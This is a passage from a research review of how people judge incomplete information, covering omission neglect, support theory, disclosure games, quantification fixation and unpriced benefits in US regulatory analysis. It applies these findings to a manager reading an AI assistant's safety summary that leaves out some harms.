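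Unlike the car experiment, the heart attack experiment also allows a comparison with real frequencies. All four groups of physicians gave their outcome a higher probability than the published research supported. Naming an outcome can therefore lead people to overestimate its probability, so a summary with a row for every conceivable harm could make readers overestimate many of them.

*Support Theory* reports that the gap between people's estimate for a whole and the sum of their estimates for its parts is larger when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. In the car experiment, students estimated frequencies, giving the number of failures out of 100 that each category caused. A manager judging the probability of a single disaster might do worse than the students did.

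Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, cite further studies in which listing the causes of an outcome made it seem more likely, including studies of financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts. The business students who divided importance among a car's features showed a similar pattern.

### Lists that make a risk seem smaller

Support theory's assumption that a more detailed description never loses support proved too strong. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 first-year students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hated some types of pets. Other students answered logically equivalent versions, which asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets".

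Across the examples, participants gave an average probability of 56.2% when the question named no instance, 57.3% when it named a typical one, such as tarantulas, and 44.6% when it named an unlikely one, such as horses. Another group studied a list of words that included the unlikely instance before answering the plain question, and their average was 55.0%. Estimates fell when the question itself named the unlikely instance, but having it in mind was not enough to lower them.

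Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that people think about a category in terms of its typical members, and that adding an atypical one weakens the impression. A line reading "handwriting decline or any other harm" might therefore worry the manager less than "any other harm" would. This doesn't contradict the car experiment, because the students there gave each cause its own number, while Sarah's readers gave one number to the whole phrase. The finding rests on only seven examples, because the researchers dropped an eighth when students' views of what was typical didn't match what the researchers had intended.

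Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of two exhaustive alternatives add up to 100%, as they roughly did for the medical students. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that even two-way totals were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and they proposed an extension of the theory to account for this.

Karmarkar and Kupor's results are more relevant to safety summaries because their lists of causes included numbers. In their first experiment, 390 people read that everyone had a 58% chance of a flea bite that would cause a new bacterial infection. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible, a second read the names of seven kinds, and a third read the same names with a separate probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. People rated the infection as less likely when they saw the separate probabilities,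 even though they had also read the total, but listing only the names did not have this effect.

Karmarkar and Kupor argue that people who see several small numbers form an impression closer to their average than to their sum. They found the effect across 13 experiments, 12 of them preregistered. In some cases, learning about an additional unlikely cause made an outcome seem less likely, even though the cause had raised its real probability. The bias also appeared in experiments that measured how participants searched for information or made decisions.

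These results suggest that adding the missing rows, the obvious remedy, could help or mislead depending on whether the rows include figures. A row for emotional dependence with no figure might remind the manager of a harm she had overlooked. If the evaluators tested for it and printed "2%" below other small percentages, the row could make the product look safer overall, even though the total risk had gone up. The fault-tree studies could not have revealed this effect, because the branches had no probabilities until the participants supplied them.

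### Whether expertise protects

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. The mechanics seem to have done a little better than that. On the same short tree, their transferred share was 41%, compared with 16% for the students and the 10% that complete forgetting would produce. But they still moved less than half of what they should have, and with only 13 mechanics on the full tree and 16 on the short one, a few unusual answers could have changed either average considerably.

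*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but they still did not adjust completely for the missing branches. The paper also suggests that more knowledgeable people relied on the causes they could recall, while less knowledgeable people relied on how easy recalling them felt.

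Because of this difference, people who try to correct themselves by thinking harder can make the error worse. In one of the paper's experiments, people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave the catch-all a lower share than people who came up with fewer. Finding many reasons was difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. If the manager, who is not an expert, tried to list 20 untested harms and got stuck at 12, she might be less worried than if she had stopped at three.

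*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* likewise found that the bias decreased with knowledge of the subject. It also found the bias among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes helping others estimate probabilities. General skill with probability evidently does not fully prevent the bias, although it might help someone who also knows the subject.

The Stanford physicians knew far more about abdominal pain than most people know about cars, but a longer list still shifted their judgements by 19 percentage points. These studies suggest that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. An experienced safety evaluator would probably put more in the last line than the manager would, but I would not expect either to put in enough. Expertise may also help less with new products. Mechanics can recall the causes a tree leaves out because they have seen thousands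 of cars that would not start, but nobody has comparable experience of a newly released assistant.

### From estimates to decisions

The students and mechanics in the car experiment did not have to act on their estimates by choosing a car or paying for a repair, and they faced no penalty for a wrong answer. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people notice and weigh missing causes, but it does not show whether the error would change their decisions.

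Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students about treatment after they read about a woman with a fever and a headache who took steroids for lupus, an immune disease. One version of the case said that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other also named four more serious possibilities, among them an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. The symptoms were identical, but 20% of students with the short version recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those with the long one.

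Of these studies, this one comes closest to the manager's decision. Fewer students chose to investigate after reading the short version, which named only a minor illness, even though it explicitly mentioned other possibilities. But the patient was imaginary, and most students in both groups decided against the scan. The students may also have taken the longer list as a hint from the case's writer that the serious diagnoses deserved attention. Redelmeier and colleagues argue against that explanation using their probability experiments, but those arguments don't rule it out here.

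In most of these experiments, people could see that the list was incomplete. The car trees had a line for all other problems, the Stanford physicians had "none of the above", and the students choosing a treatment read that many diagnoses were possible. Participants in the first two studies even had to put a number on the remainder, which should have made them think about it at least briefly. Many safety summaries have no such line. A manager whose summary covers only cyberattacks and medical advice never has to decide how much risk lies elsewhere, so she could easily give it less weight than the students did. This is a guess, because researchers can't calculate a transferred share when readers have nowhere to enter a number for the remainder.

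## Missing information that readers overlook, penalise or fill in

Since the 1970s, consumer psychologists have studied how people respond to missing information by giving them incomplete product descriptions and asking for a rating or a choice. In some experiments people hardly reacted to the missing facts, in others they judged the product less favourably, and in others they guessed the missing facts.

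### Overlooking the gap

Sanbonmatsu and colleagues explain omission neglect as a result of people misjudging which features are important. Most people have no fixed idea of what matters in a bicycle or a car, so they take their criteria from the description. The features they read about then seem important, and they don't think of the others.

In a bicycle experiment, students had 90 seconds to read what cycling enthusiasts thought of "Brand H". Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paintwork, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the description away and asked the students to write down the four to eight features that matter most when judging a bicycle. On average, students named 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four from the other description. Each set of features was the unseen one for some of the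 students, so the difference doesn't simply mean that one set was more important.

The tendency was about as strong when the enthusiasts' comments were unfavourable. A description with little information can therefore make a product look worse or better than it should. If both of the manager's rows had shown high risk, omission neglect might have led her to judge the assistant too harshly, although she would still have given emotional dependence too little weight.

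Seeing a second product can help people notice what a description leaves out. In another of the experiments, 83 students read a transcript of a radio programme promoting cars from a local dealer. The transcript described Brand A, which cost under $12,000 and had three attractive features. For 37 of the students, it also described Brand B, which was in the same price range and had six attractive features that Brand A's description didn't mention. Students who read only about Brand A gave it an average rating of 1.29 on a scale from −4 to +4, while those who read about both cars gave it 0.66. Only the first group tended to name Brand A's features as the important ones in a car.

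Once the researchers controlled for these views about importance, Brand B no longer had a significant effect on Brand A's rating. This fits the idea that Brand B reminded students of what they didn't know about Brand A. But Brand B also sounded like the better car, and Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this contrast may also have lowered Brand A's rating.

The researchers describe judgements from short descriptions as both too extreme and too confident, but their evidence on extremity is stronger. In the experiment with car features, students who saw a short list rated the car 1.65, and those who saw a long list rated it 0.31. Their confidence differed by only 0.3 points, which could easily have been chance, and seeing Brand B did not reliably lower confidence either. In the researchers' earlier camera study, most readers were as confident after a few facts as after many. People evidently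 don't become less confident when they know less, but there is little sign that a short description makes them more confident.

Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more likely to notice missing information when judging something near rather than distant, and when thinking concretely rather than abstractly. If this carries over to safety, a manager approving next week's release might notice more omissions than a board setting policy for next year.

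Mood may also affect whether people notice missing information. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) reports four experiments with 476 participants in which a good mood made people more sensitive to omissions. In the first, 39 students did a word-association task with either pleasant or neutral words, then read an advertisement listing four good features of a pen. Students who had seen pleasant words were less keen to buy the pen, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and gave lower ratings to four features the advertisement had omitted, but not to the four it had mentioned. On its own, this would be weak evidence that they had noticed the omissions, because the experiment was small and lower ratings could have other causes. But in two of the later experiments, people in a good mood also said they wanted more information.

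### Holding the gap against the product

Other studies found that people do react to missing facts, often by lowering their ratings. Jekel and colleagues include Yates, Jagacinski and Faber (1978) and the television study, *More than Meets the Eye*, among the studies in which people took missing information as a bad sign because it seemed to have been left out deliberately.

However, readers may give a lower rating without being suspicious of the missing information. Suppose a product scores 8 out of 10 for safety on two tests and has no score on a third. A reader who notices the gap assumes a third score and averages all three, while a reader who doesn't notice averages only the two. The table shows the resulting ratings for this product and for one that scores 2 on both tests.

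| What the reader does about the missing score | Product with two 8s | Product with two 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks it | 8 | 2 |
| Assumes it resembles the other two | 8 | 2 |
| Assumes an average score of 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Suspects a bad score of 2 | 6 | 2 |

A reader who assumes that a missing score is average will lower their rating of a product that does well on the visible tests, even without distrusting anyone. To separate this effect from distrust, researchers need to study products that do badly on the visible tests, because assuming an average score would raise their ratings. According to Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, people in earlier studies usually assumed that a missing feature was average or slightly below average. Much of the apparent penalty for missing information may therefore be ordinary caution rather than distrust.

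The table also shows why omission neglect is hard to prove from ratings. A reader who never notices that a score is missing gives the same rating as one who assumes it matches the others. The lists of important features in the bicycle and car experiments are useful because they give some indication of what people were thinking about.

Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement between the two groups of studies. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues point out that the amount of information affects ratings when each person judges several products described in different detail, but often does not when each person sees only one version. Someone who has just read a full description of one television can see what the next description lacks. The television study asked people about purchases with varying amounts of missing information, which may have exposed the gaps. The manager, who has one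 summary of one assistant, is like someone who sees only one version. A regulator comparing summaries from five companies would be more likely to notice a missing row.

### Filling the gap from what is shown

When people notice that information is missing, they often guess it. They may assume that a beautiful product also works well, or use the average of similar cases they have seen. These guesses can be quite good when people have information about how the known and unknown facts relate.

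In stock-picking experiments by Jekel and colleagues, participants tended to change how they inferred missing expert verdicts to suit each block of trials. In one block, each expert's verdicts on the two stocks had differed in 90% of past cases, so if an expert recommended one stock and the verdict on the other was missing, the missing verdict was probably negative. In another block, verdicts had differed in only 55% of cases, but 73% of all verdicts were positive, so the general rate was a better guide. Participants did similarly well in a later experiment in which they had to learn the rates from experience.

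The manager could make a similar inference if she had results from a dozen earlier assistants showing how often poor medical advice and emotional dependence occurred together. Without them, she would be relying on a general feeling that safe products are safe in every respect.

In *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue that people who infer a missing fact feel that they know it, become more confident and often go ahead with a choice. People who can't think of a plausible value remain uncertain and tend to avoid deciding. They may postpone the choice, hand it to someone else, accept the default or leave things as they are.

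Even a reader who notices missing information and can't fill it in may not act cautiously. If nothing ships until the manager signs a form, putting off the decision protects users. But if the release goes ahead on Friday unless somebody objects, doing nothing has the same result as deciding that emotional dependence doesn't matter. No experiment here tested this with safety decisions, but it follows from what people do when they avoid choosing.

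### Comparing products with different gaps

A company choosing between two rival assistants may find that their evaluators tested for different harms. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, studied choices of this kind with about 3,000 people whom they recruited at an airport and a science museum. In one version, the portable computers were roughly as follows:

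| Computer | Memory | Speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 MB | Not given | 8 hours |
| B | Not given | 166 MHz | 3 hours |
| C | More than A | Slower than B | Not given |

Any two of these computers can be compared on exactly one attribute. A has a longer battery life than B, B is faster than C, and C has more memory than A. Kivetz and Simonson expected people to favour whichever computer was better on the shared attribute. Slovic and MacPhillamy had found a similar tendency in a 1970s experiment. People predicting the difference between two students' college grades gave a test score more weight when both students had one than when only one did.

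When separate groups each made one of the choices, 62% preferred A to B, 64% preferred B to C and 79% preferred C to A. No ranking of the three computers fits all three majorities. Majorities can form a circle like this even if every individual is consistent, so Kivetz and Simonson asked another 94 people to make all three choices. Twenty-six of them (28%) chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as predicted, while only one person made the three opposite choices. The predicted pattern was less common for yogurts (14%) and cordless phones (12%), but again almost no one made all three opposite choices.

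So most people were consistent when they made all three choices. Kivetz and Simonson think this consistency understates the problem, because some people probably remembered their earlier answers and tried to match them. In any case, buyers usually face only one such choice, so they have no chance to notice a contradiction.

The researchers also asked 115 people to explain their choices in writing. One person saw a health club's missing driving time as a serious drawback because they thought a long drive would make a workout too time-consuming. Another said the driving time didn't matter as long as the workout was good. Across health clubs, yogurts and phones, people held a missing fact against an option in 20% of cases when the option was worse on the shared attribute and 10% when it was better. They explicitly dismissed the missing fact in 1% of cases when the option was worse and 12% when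 it was better.

People seem to form a preference from the information they can compare, then judge the importance of the missing information in a way that supports that preference. They did this even though they had noticed that information was missing. Those who chose the option that was worse on the attribute known for both options rated the decision's difficulty at 4.1 out of 10, compared with 3.4 for everyone else, so finding the choice easy did not mean it was sound.

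Each pair contains different information, so people might reasonably infer different missing values each time. To test whether this explained the circular pattern, Kivetz and Simonson described all three computers to everyone before revealing which two were available. The pattern remained even though everyone now had the same basis for inferences. It also remained when the researchers described the options in sentences instead of a table. However, only 46% of people who enjoy effortful thinking chose B over C, compared with 75% of those who enjoy it less.

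If two rival assistants both have cyberattack results but evaluators tested only one for emotional dependence, decision-makers may well choose between them on the cyberattack results. If the assistant not tested for dependence has the better cyberattack results, its supporters will probably find reasons to treat dependence as a minor issue. This extrapolates from choices of laptops and yogurt, which put nobody at risk of harm, but the process Kivetz and Simonson describe doesn't depend on the product.

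### Unknown risks and unknown odds

Research on risk perception suggests that people may fear a hazard more, rather than discount it, when it is poorly understood. From the late 1970s, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how much dread they inspire, how new they are and how well science understands them. Hazards that people saw as new, invisible and poorly understood, such as nuclear power and genetic technology, often seemed more threatening than familiar ones with worse records. But dread influenced perceived risk more than newness or poor understanding did, and some poorly understood hazards caused little concern.

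Participants in these surveys saw the name of each hazard. The finding may apply to a manager who reads "emotional dependence: not tested" and imagines the worst, but it provides little evidence about a manager whose summary never mentions the harm.

A related tendency is ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities. The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. When drawing a red ball wins a prize, people usually prefer to draw from the first urn, and they still prefer it when black wins instead. The second urn can't hold fewer than 50 balls of each colour, so they must dislike not knowing the odds.

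Suppose the manager could release either of two assistants. Evaluators have measured a 10% chance of serious emotional dependence for one. They haven't tested the other, but everything she knows about it also suggests a 10% chance. An ambiguity-averse manager would choose the tested assistant. She would be giving the unmeasured harm at least as much weight as her information justifies, rather than discounting it. But she can only react this way if she notices that a probability is missing, whereas the person choosing in Ellsberg's problem already knows that one mix of balls is unknown.

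### Results that somebody withheld

The gaps considered so far may have innocent explanations. According to the unravelling argument, readers should judge a gap much more harshly if the company has a result and won't publish it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published versions of this argument in 1981.

Suppose a safety test gives scores from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest and each score is equally common. If companies with 4s and 5s publish first, then those with 3s, then those with 2s, the average score among companies that haven't published falls from 3 to 2, then to 1.5, then to 1.

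The process depends on readers lowering their estimate at every step. If they keep assuming a 3, companies with a 1 or 2 can stay silent for ever, and readers will overrate them by an average of 1.5 points.

The unravelling also depends on every company having run the test. Suppose that 50 out of 100 companies never did, and that readers cannot tell which. The other 50 are spread evenly across scores from 1 to 5, with ten at each score. If those with a 1 or 2 stay silent, the silent group contains 50 untested companies, which would have averaged 3, and 20 tested ones that average 1.5, giving an overall average of about 2.6. A company with a 2 is better off staying silent and one with a 3 is better off publishing, so the unravelling stops there. Readers should then treat silence as moderately bad news, not as the worst possible score.

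The laboratory game of Jin and colleagues is closer to the simpler case, because all the senders had information to disclose. The players' stated beliefs help to explain why senders still benefited from withholding it. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average, so they apparently withheld information because they could tell that it would work. Receivers mostly acted on their beliefs, so the problem was that many believed the hidden information was better than it was.

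Like those receivers, a manager is unlikely to get repeated feedback, because she rarely finds out what a blank row would have shown. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure recommends that policymakers help customers understand what non-disclosure means.

### Readers who see only part of the evidence

Players in a disclosure game have to infer the other side's strategy. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that difficulty by telling participants how a computer would select their information. They had to estimate the average of six numbers that the computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one draw and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining draws on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding others if there were fewer than three, and hid the rest. Participants answered questions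 to show that they understood the procedure, and they earned money for accurate estimates.

Suppose a participant sees 130, guesses "above", and then sees 110, 130 and 150. The computer would have shown any draw above 100, so the two hidden draws must both be below 100. Draws below 100 average 70, so the best estimate is (130 + 110 + 130 + 150 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. A participant who averages only the four visible numbers will say 130.

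Enke compared these participants with a control group that saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden draw. Both groups had the same information, but their estimates differed considerably. People who had to work out the hidden draws estimated too high if their first draw was above 100 and too low if it was below. Few made partial corrections. Among participants who followed a stable method, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden draws or averaged only the draws they could see.

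Enke tested whether the second group knew that numbers were missing but couldn't work out how to correct for the selection. In a version without selection, participants saw four random draws and knew that four others existed and what their expected average was. Many still averaged only the visible draws. In another test, a hidden draw was always 70 for anyone who had guessed "above", and the visible numbers were either simple or awkward. Participants spent longer on the awkward numbers but neglected the hidden draws more. An on-screen reminder to consider the hidden draws cut this neglect by about half.

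These results suggest that the hidden draws didn't come to mind for many participants, especially when they were busy with arithmetic. That is a reason not to rely too heavily on the earlier experiments in which people drew sensible conclusions from a politician's silence or a biased sample of birds, because knowing the selection rule helps only if the reader thinks to use it. A missing row might be harder to think of on a dashboard with 40 measured rows than on a page with two, although Enke's numbers are very different from safety data and nobody in the experiment had to look for a missing category.

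### What decides between the responses

The evidence is strongest that people overlook missing information when nothing brings it to mind. The experiments with a second car and with Enke's reminder directly varied whether people were prompted to notice the gap, and people's judgements changed in both. The evidence on the effect of knowledge is weaker, because Sanbonmatsu and colleagues compared people who already differed in how much they knew about bicycles, and very few knew a lot.

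Readers who notice that information is missing seem to penalise the gap or not depending on the likely reason for it. The studies that Jekel and colleagues survey fit this pattern. But the disclosure game shows that many people are too trusting even when the other side has an obvious motive to hide bad news. Suspicion probably also depends on people's experience of what undisclosed information has turned out to mean, which would explain why feedback matters in the game.

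The stock-picking experiments show that people fill a gap sensibly when they have figures linking the missing fact to the known ones. Without such figures, people may assume that an unmeasured harm resembles the measured ones, but this is more of a guess. Kivetz and Simonson's results suggest that an existing preference also affects how people treat gaps, because they excused gaps in the option they favoured and complained about gaps in the other.

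None of these studies used a safety summary or asked anyone to approve a product that might hurt people. The manager reads one page about one assistant, written by colleagues she has no reason to distrust, and she would probably like to release it on time. Judging by the consumer evidence, she is likely to overlook the missing row or assume the best about it. But she has the relatives' messages, which could have the same effect as Enke's reminder if she thinks of them while reading the summary.

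## Harms described in words beside harms given as numbers

Some summaries mention a harm but give no figure for it. Suppose the evaluators add a third row to the manager's page, below the two percentages, that reads "emotional dependence: moderate concern". She is now unlikely to overlook the harm, but she has to weigh a phrase against two numbers.

The most direct evidence on how people weigh descriptions in words against numbers comes from Chang and colleagues. They ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants, including one in which people chose between conference sites, and they count 20 of the 21 as showing quantification fixation.

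### The same facts in two formats

Most of the other experiments use the same design as the conference-site experiment, but some show the attribute without a number as icons or a partly filled bar instead of words.

In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between Hotel Luxe, which cost $400 a night and had five stars, and Hotel Milton, which cost $100 and had three. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, while the other half saw the ratings as rows of stars and the prices in dollars. In the first group, 51.6% chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0% in the second.

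The difference between $100 and $400 may feel larger than the difference between one cash symbol and four, so Chang and colleagues repeated the test with school grades, which are familiar both as letters and as percentages. Participants chose between two internship applicants, one better at calculus and the other at management. They chose the better management student 83.8% of the time when management grades were percentages and calculus grades were letters, compared with 68.9% when the formats were swapped.

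These comparisons don't show what people would choose if both attributes had the same format. Another experiment tested this by asking 2,000 people which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing and a 70% chance of staying at the company, and the other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. The verbal versions used phrases such as "almost certain", and a key gave the matching percentages.

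| What participants saw as a number | Share promoting the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both chances | 27.9% |
| Neither chance | 32.7% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, so people made roughly the same choices whether they saw only numbers or only words. Mixing the formats shifted their choices in either direction. A summary written entirely in words might distort the balance between harms less than one with figures for only some of them, although it would also give the manager less information.

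The manager, however, is deciding whether to release one assistant, rather than choosing between two. *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* reports an experiment closer to her position, in which each participant saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. Of those who saw Hotel Luxe, 72.4% booked it when only its rating was given as a number, and 40.2% when only its price was. Quantification fixation can evidently affect a yes-or-no decision, but the format made no reliable difference to bookings at the other hotel, Hotel Milton.

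### Choices with real money

People might take more care when their choice has consequences. To test this, Chang and colleagues had 1,000 online participants each hire another worker and paid them five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. Participants saw the candidates' scores on a maths game and an angles game, with one game's scores shown as numbers and the other's as bars. They chose the candidate with the better maths score 66.5% of the time when maths scores were shown as numbers and 54.5% of the time when they were shown as bars.

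This choice, unlike the choice of a hotel, had a better answer, because maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angles scores did. Participants who saw the angles score as a number earned 26 cents on average, compared with 28 cents for the others. The loss is small, but it shows that people can favour less useful information when it is given as a number. The same tendency helped participants when the maths score was the number.

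The researchers also let people decide which of two environmental charities would receive a real $1 donation. One had a better score for accountability and finance, and the other for culture and community. Among 701 people who took part in person, 56.7% chose the charity with the better finance score when the finance score was given as a number, compared with 41.4% when the culture score was given as a number. In a sample of 602 adults chosen to represent the US population, the figures were 56.0% and 25.9%.

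The researchers also advertised a vote on Facebook and Instagram to decide which charity should receive $1,000. They hoped for 1,000 voters, but only 236 took part. The charity with the better finance score won 48.3% of votes when finance was given as a number and 35.6% when culture was. The difference fits the same pattern, but with so few voters it could have been chance.

### Why numbers might weigh more

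Chang and colleagues propose that numbers are easier to compare than words. A reader can see at once that 90 is 15 more than 75, but needs more effort to say how far "excellent" is above "good". People then rely more on the difference they can judge easily.

Awkward numbers may have less influence than simple ones. In one experiment, 2,000 people chose between two plans for a park, one with more benefit to the community and the other more efficient. Only one of these qualities was given as a number. Some people saw simple scores, 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92. With simple scores, people chose the plan with more benefit 84.1% of the time when benefit was given as a number and 75.0% when efficiency was. With awkward scores, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so giving benefit as a number no longer made people more likely to choose that plan.

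A second version of the experiment, with different scores, gave weaker support for the explanation that ease of comparison causes the effect. Awkward numbers reduced the effect from about 34 percentage points to about 25, which leaves most of it unexplained. Participants' ratings of how easy they found each format, and how comfortable and confident they felt with it, accounted for only some of the effect, which also suggests that ease of comparison is only part of the cause.

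In the representative sample, people who said they were comfortable with numbers showed more quantification fixation. Actual skill with numbers, measured with four questions, made no reliable difference. The researchers couldn't randomly assign comfort with numbers, so something else about these people may explain the result. Still, it gives little reason to expect a manager who likes working with metrics to be less susceptible.

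Readers might also give a harm more weight because the fact that someone measured it may be a sign that it matters more, and doing so would not be an obvious mistake. Chang and colleagues tested whether people make this inference by showing 500 people an empty restaurant listing, with either the cost or the journey marked as a number to be filled in, and asking which mattered more. When cost was marked as the number, 72.4% of people said cost mattered more, compared with 76.4% when the journey was marked, so there was no sign that a number made an attribute seem more important.

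That may be too easy a test, because most people already know how much they care about restaurant prices. The manager may never have had to rank emotional dependence against cyberattacks, so she has more reason to look for clues about what her evaluators consider serious.

Further experiments counted against some simpler explanations. The effect was just as strong when the number was a range, such as $25 to $45, so it does not seem to depend on numbers looking precise. It also persisted when participants had to wait ten seconds before choosing. In another test, 77.6% of those asked recognized that a difference shown in bars was the same size as one shown in numbers, and being asked about this did not reduce the effect on their choices.

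### How much carries over to safety

Only one of the experiments included safety as an attribute, and it produced the largest effect. A thousand people chose between two similarly priced used cars. One car scored 91 out of 100 for its general condition and 74 for safety, and the other scored the reverse. When condition was shown as a number and safety as a bar, 62.8% chose the less safe car, compared with 23.6% when the formats were swapped.

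No group saw both scores as numbers, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from people underweighting safety in one version and how much from people underweighting condition in the other. A buyer may also reasonably accept a somewhat less safe car in better condition, and the choice was hypothetical. We therefore can't conclude that bars made 39% of people neglect safety.

Most of the other attributes were not harms, and participants had a fairly precise description of both. Safety summaries usually don't define "moderate concern." If the manager doesn't know whether it means a 2% or a 20% chance of serious dependence, her difficulty is partly a lack of information, not just the format. That doesn't justify treating the harm as small, but her situation differs from that of someone choosing between conference sites who can see the scale.

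Numbers may also have less influence in moral decisions. Chang and colleagues suggest that people might find relying on figures distasteful when making ethical trade-offs, and might then rely too much on the descriptions. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* offers some support for this. Participants tended to favour the more effective treatment programme when they had to adjust one programme until it matched the other, but less so when they chose between programmes or rated them. The paper suggests that emotionally charged qualities may better predict these choices and ratings. A harrowing message from a relative could similarly outweigh two reassuring percentages.

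One team ran all 21 experiments, and it leaves open whether people neglect information without numbers or are drawn to information with them. Either tendency would lead the manager to give the verbal row too little weight relative to the figures.

### Benefits without a price

Government regulators face a version of the same problem. Since the 1980s, US presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules, in dollars where possible. The benefit of a safety rule is mostly the harm it prevents. When an agency can't put a dollar value on that benefit, readers see a harm described in words beside a cost in dollars.

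Costs are usually easier to price than benefits. Sinden (2019) points out in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits* that equipment for cleaning chimney smoke has a purchase price, while early deaths and damaged ecosystems do not. She examined 45 analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared for major rules between 2002 and 2015. In 80% of them, for lack of data, the agency's figures left out at least one type of benefit that the agency itself had called important, significant or substantial, or potentially so.

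The problem extends beyond the EPA. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, Masur and Posner (2016) studied 106 analyses of major rules that US agencies issued from 2010 to 2013. Two fully quantified both costs and benefits, and 36 quantified no benefits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* cites an official count for fiscal year 2023, in which 36.7% of 30 major rules "did not quantify either costs or benefits". That figure excludes rules that mainly redistribute federal money.

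These counts show how often agencies leave effects out of the figures, but not how anyone weighed those effects afterwards. An agency may also have reason to call an unpriced benefit important, since that helps justify its rule.

### Are unpriced benefits treated as zero?

Critics have long argued that decision-makers discount harms described in words when other harms are given as numbers. Laurence Tribe, a legal scholar, warned in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that numerical evidence in court would dwarf "soft variables", considerations that are hard to quantify. Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made a related case against pricing health and nature in *Priceless* (2004). Daniel Cole, another scholar, quoted by Sinden, wrote that environmental goods without a market price "are still frequently assigned a value of zero" because agencies exclude them from their analyses.

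Some scholars recommend a value of zero for anything an agency can't quantify. Masur and Posner reject this, and their examples show that agencies don't always do it. The Department of Agriculture changed the rules for school lunches at an estimated cost of $3.189 billion without pricing any benefit. The Department of Justice required prisons to take steps against rape at an estimated cost of $468.5 million a year without estimating the total benefits. If officials had counted the unpriced benefits as zero, both rules would have appeared to have costs and no benefits.

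Other examples are less informative. A rule on the water that ships discharge was expected to cost $92 million a year and bring priced benefits of $141 million to $240 million, so it would have passed even if officials had ignored every other benefit. They could still have neglected the unpriced benefits when deciding how strict to make the rule. Masur and Posner raise this possibility for the Obama administration's limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. Those limits showed large net benefits in dollars, but stricter ones might have been justified if the EPA had priced the other benefits.

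A sample of issued rules also doesn't show how often agencies abandoned a rule because the priced benefits were too small. Statutes sometimes require agencies to issue a rule whatever the result of the analysis. The school and prison examples therefore show that officials don't always treat unpriced benefits as zero, but not whether officials usually give them enough weight.

Masur and Posner suspect that agencies err in both directions. An agency may regulate too little because it hasn't counted every benefit, or it may use an unpriced benefit to justify a rule without knowing whether the benefit exceeds the cost. They also think agencies could often produce at least a partial estimate but find it safer not to. A rule is embarrassing and vulnerable in court if the agency's own analysis shows that the costs exceed the benefits, so officials may prefer to say that the benefits can't be quantified.

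Sinden has more sympathy for the agencies because, in her view, the data often do not exist. She concludes that rules should rely more on other methods, such as health-based standards. Sunstein, in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, accepts that regulators may be able to identify possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and that a full analysis may then be impossible. The legal scholars Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore, who want to reform cost-benefit analysis rather than abandon it, also list "ignored benefits" among its biases. The disagreement is thus partly about what to do when a number is missing, and less about whether missing numbers can distort a decision.

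### A court reads the figures

Even if an agency properly weighs a benefit it hasn't priced, others may not. The EPA's limits on mercury from power plants were estimated to cost $9.6 billion, but the agency priced only about $5 million of mercury-related benefits, all from preventing harm to children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish while pregnant. According to Sinden, the estimate covered only IQ loss, and only from fish caught recreationally in US waters. It left out commercially caught fish, which accounted for most of the exposure.

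The EPA discussed many other harms at length, including memory loss, heart disease and damage to wildlife, and cited research on them. It clearly thought them serious enough to regulate. But in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that nobody would call it rational to impose billions of dollars in economic costs for "a few dollars" in health or environmental benefits.

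Masur and Posner say the EPA's decision not to price the other benefits was fatal to the rule. That is plausible, but the Court's legal objection was that the EPA had failed to consider costs before deciding that regulation was appropriate. We can't know whether a larger estimate would have changed the result. Scalia's comparison still shows how easily a reader can repeat the two dollar figures and omit the pages of description.

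### Taking a price away

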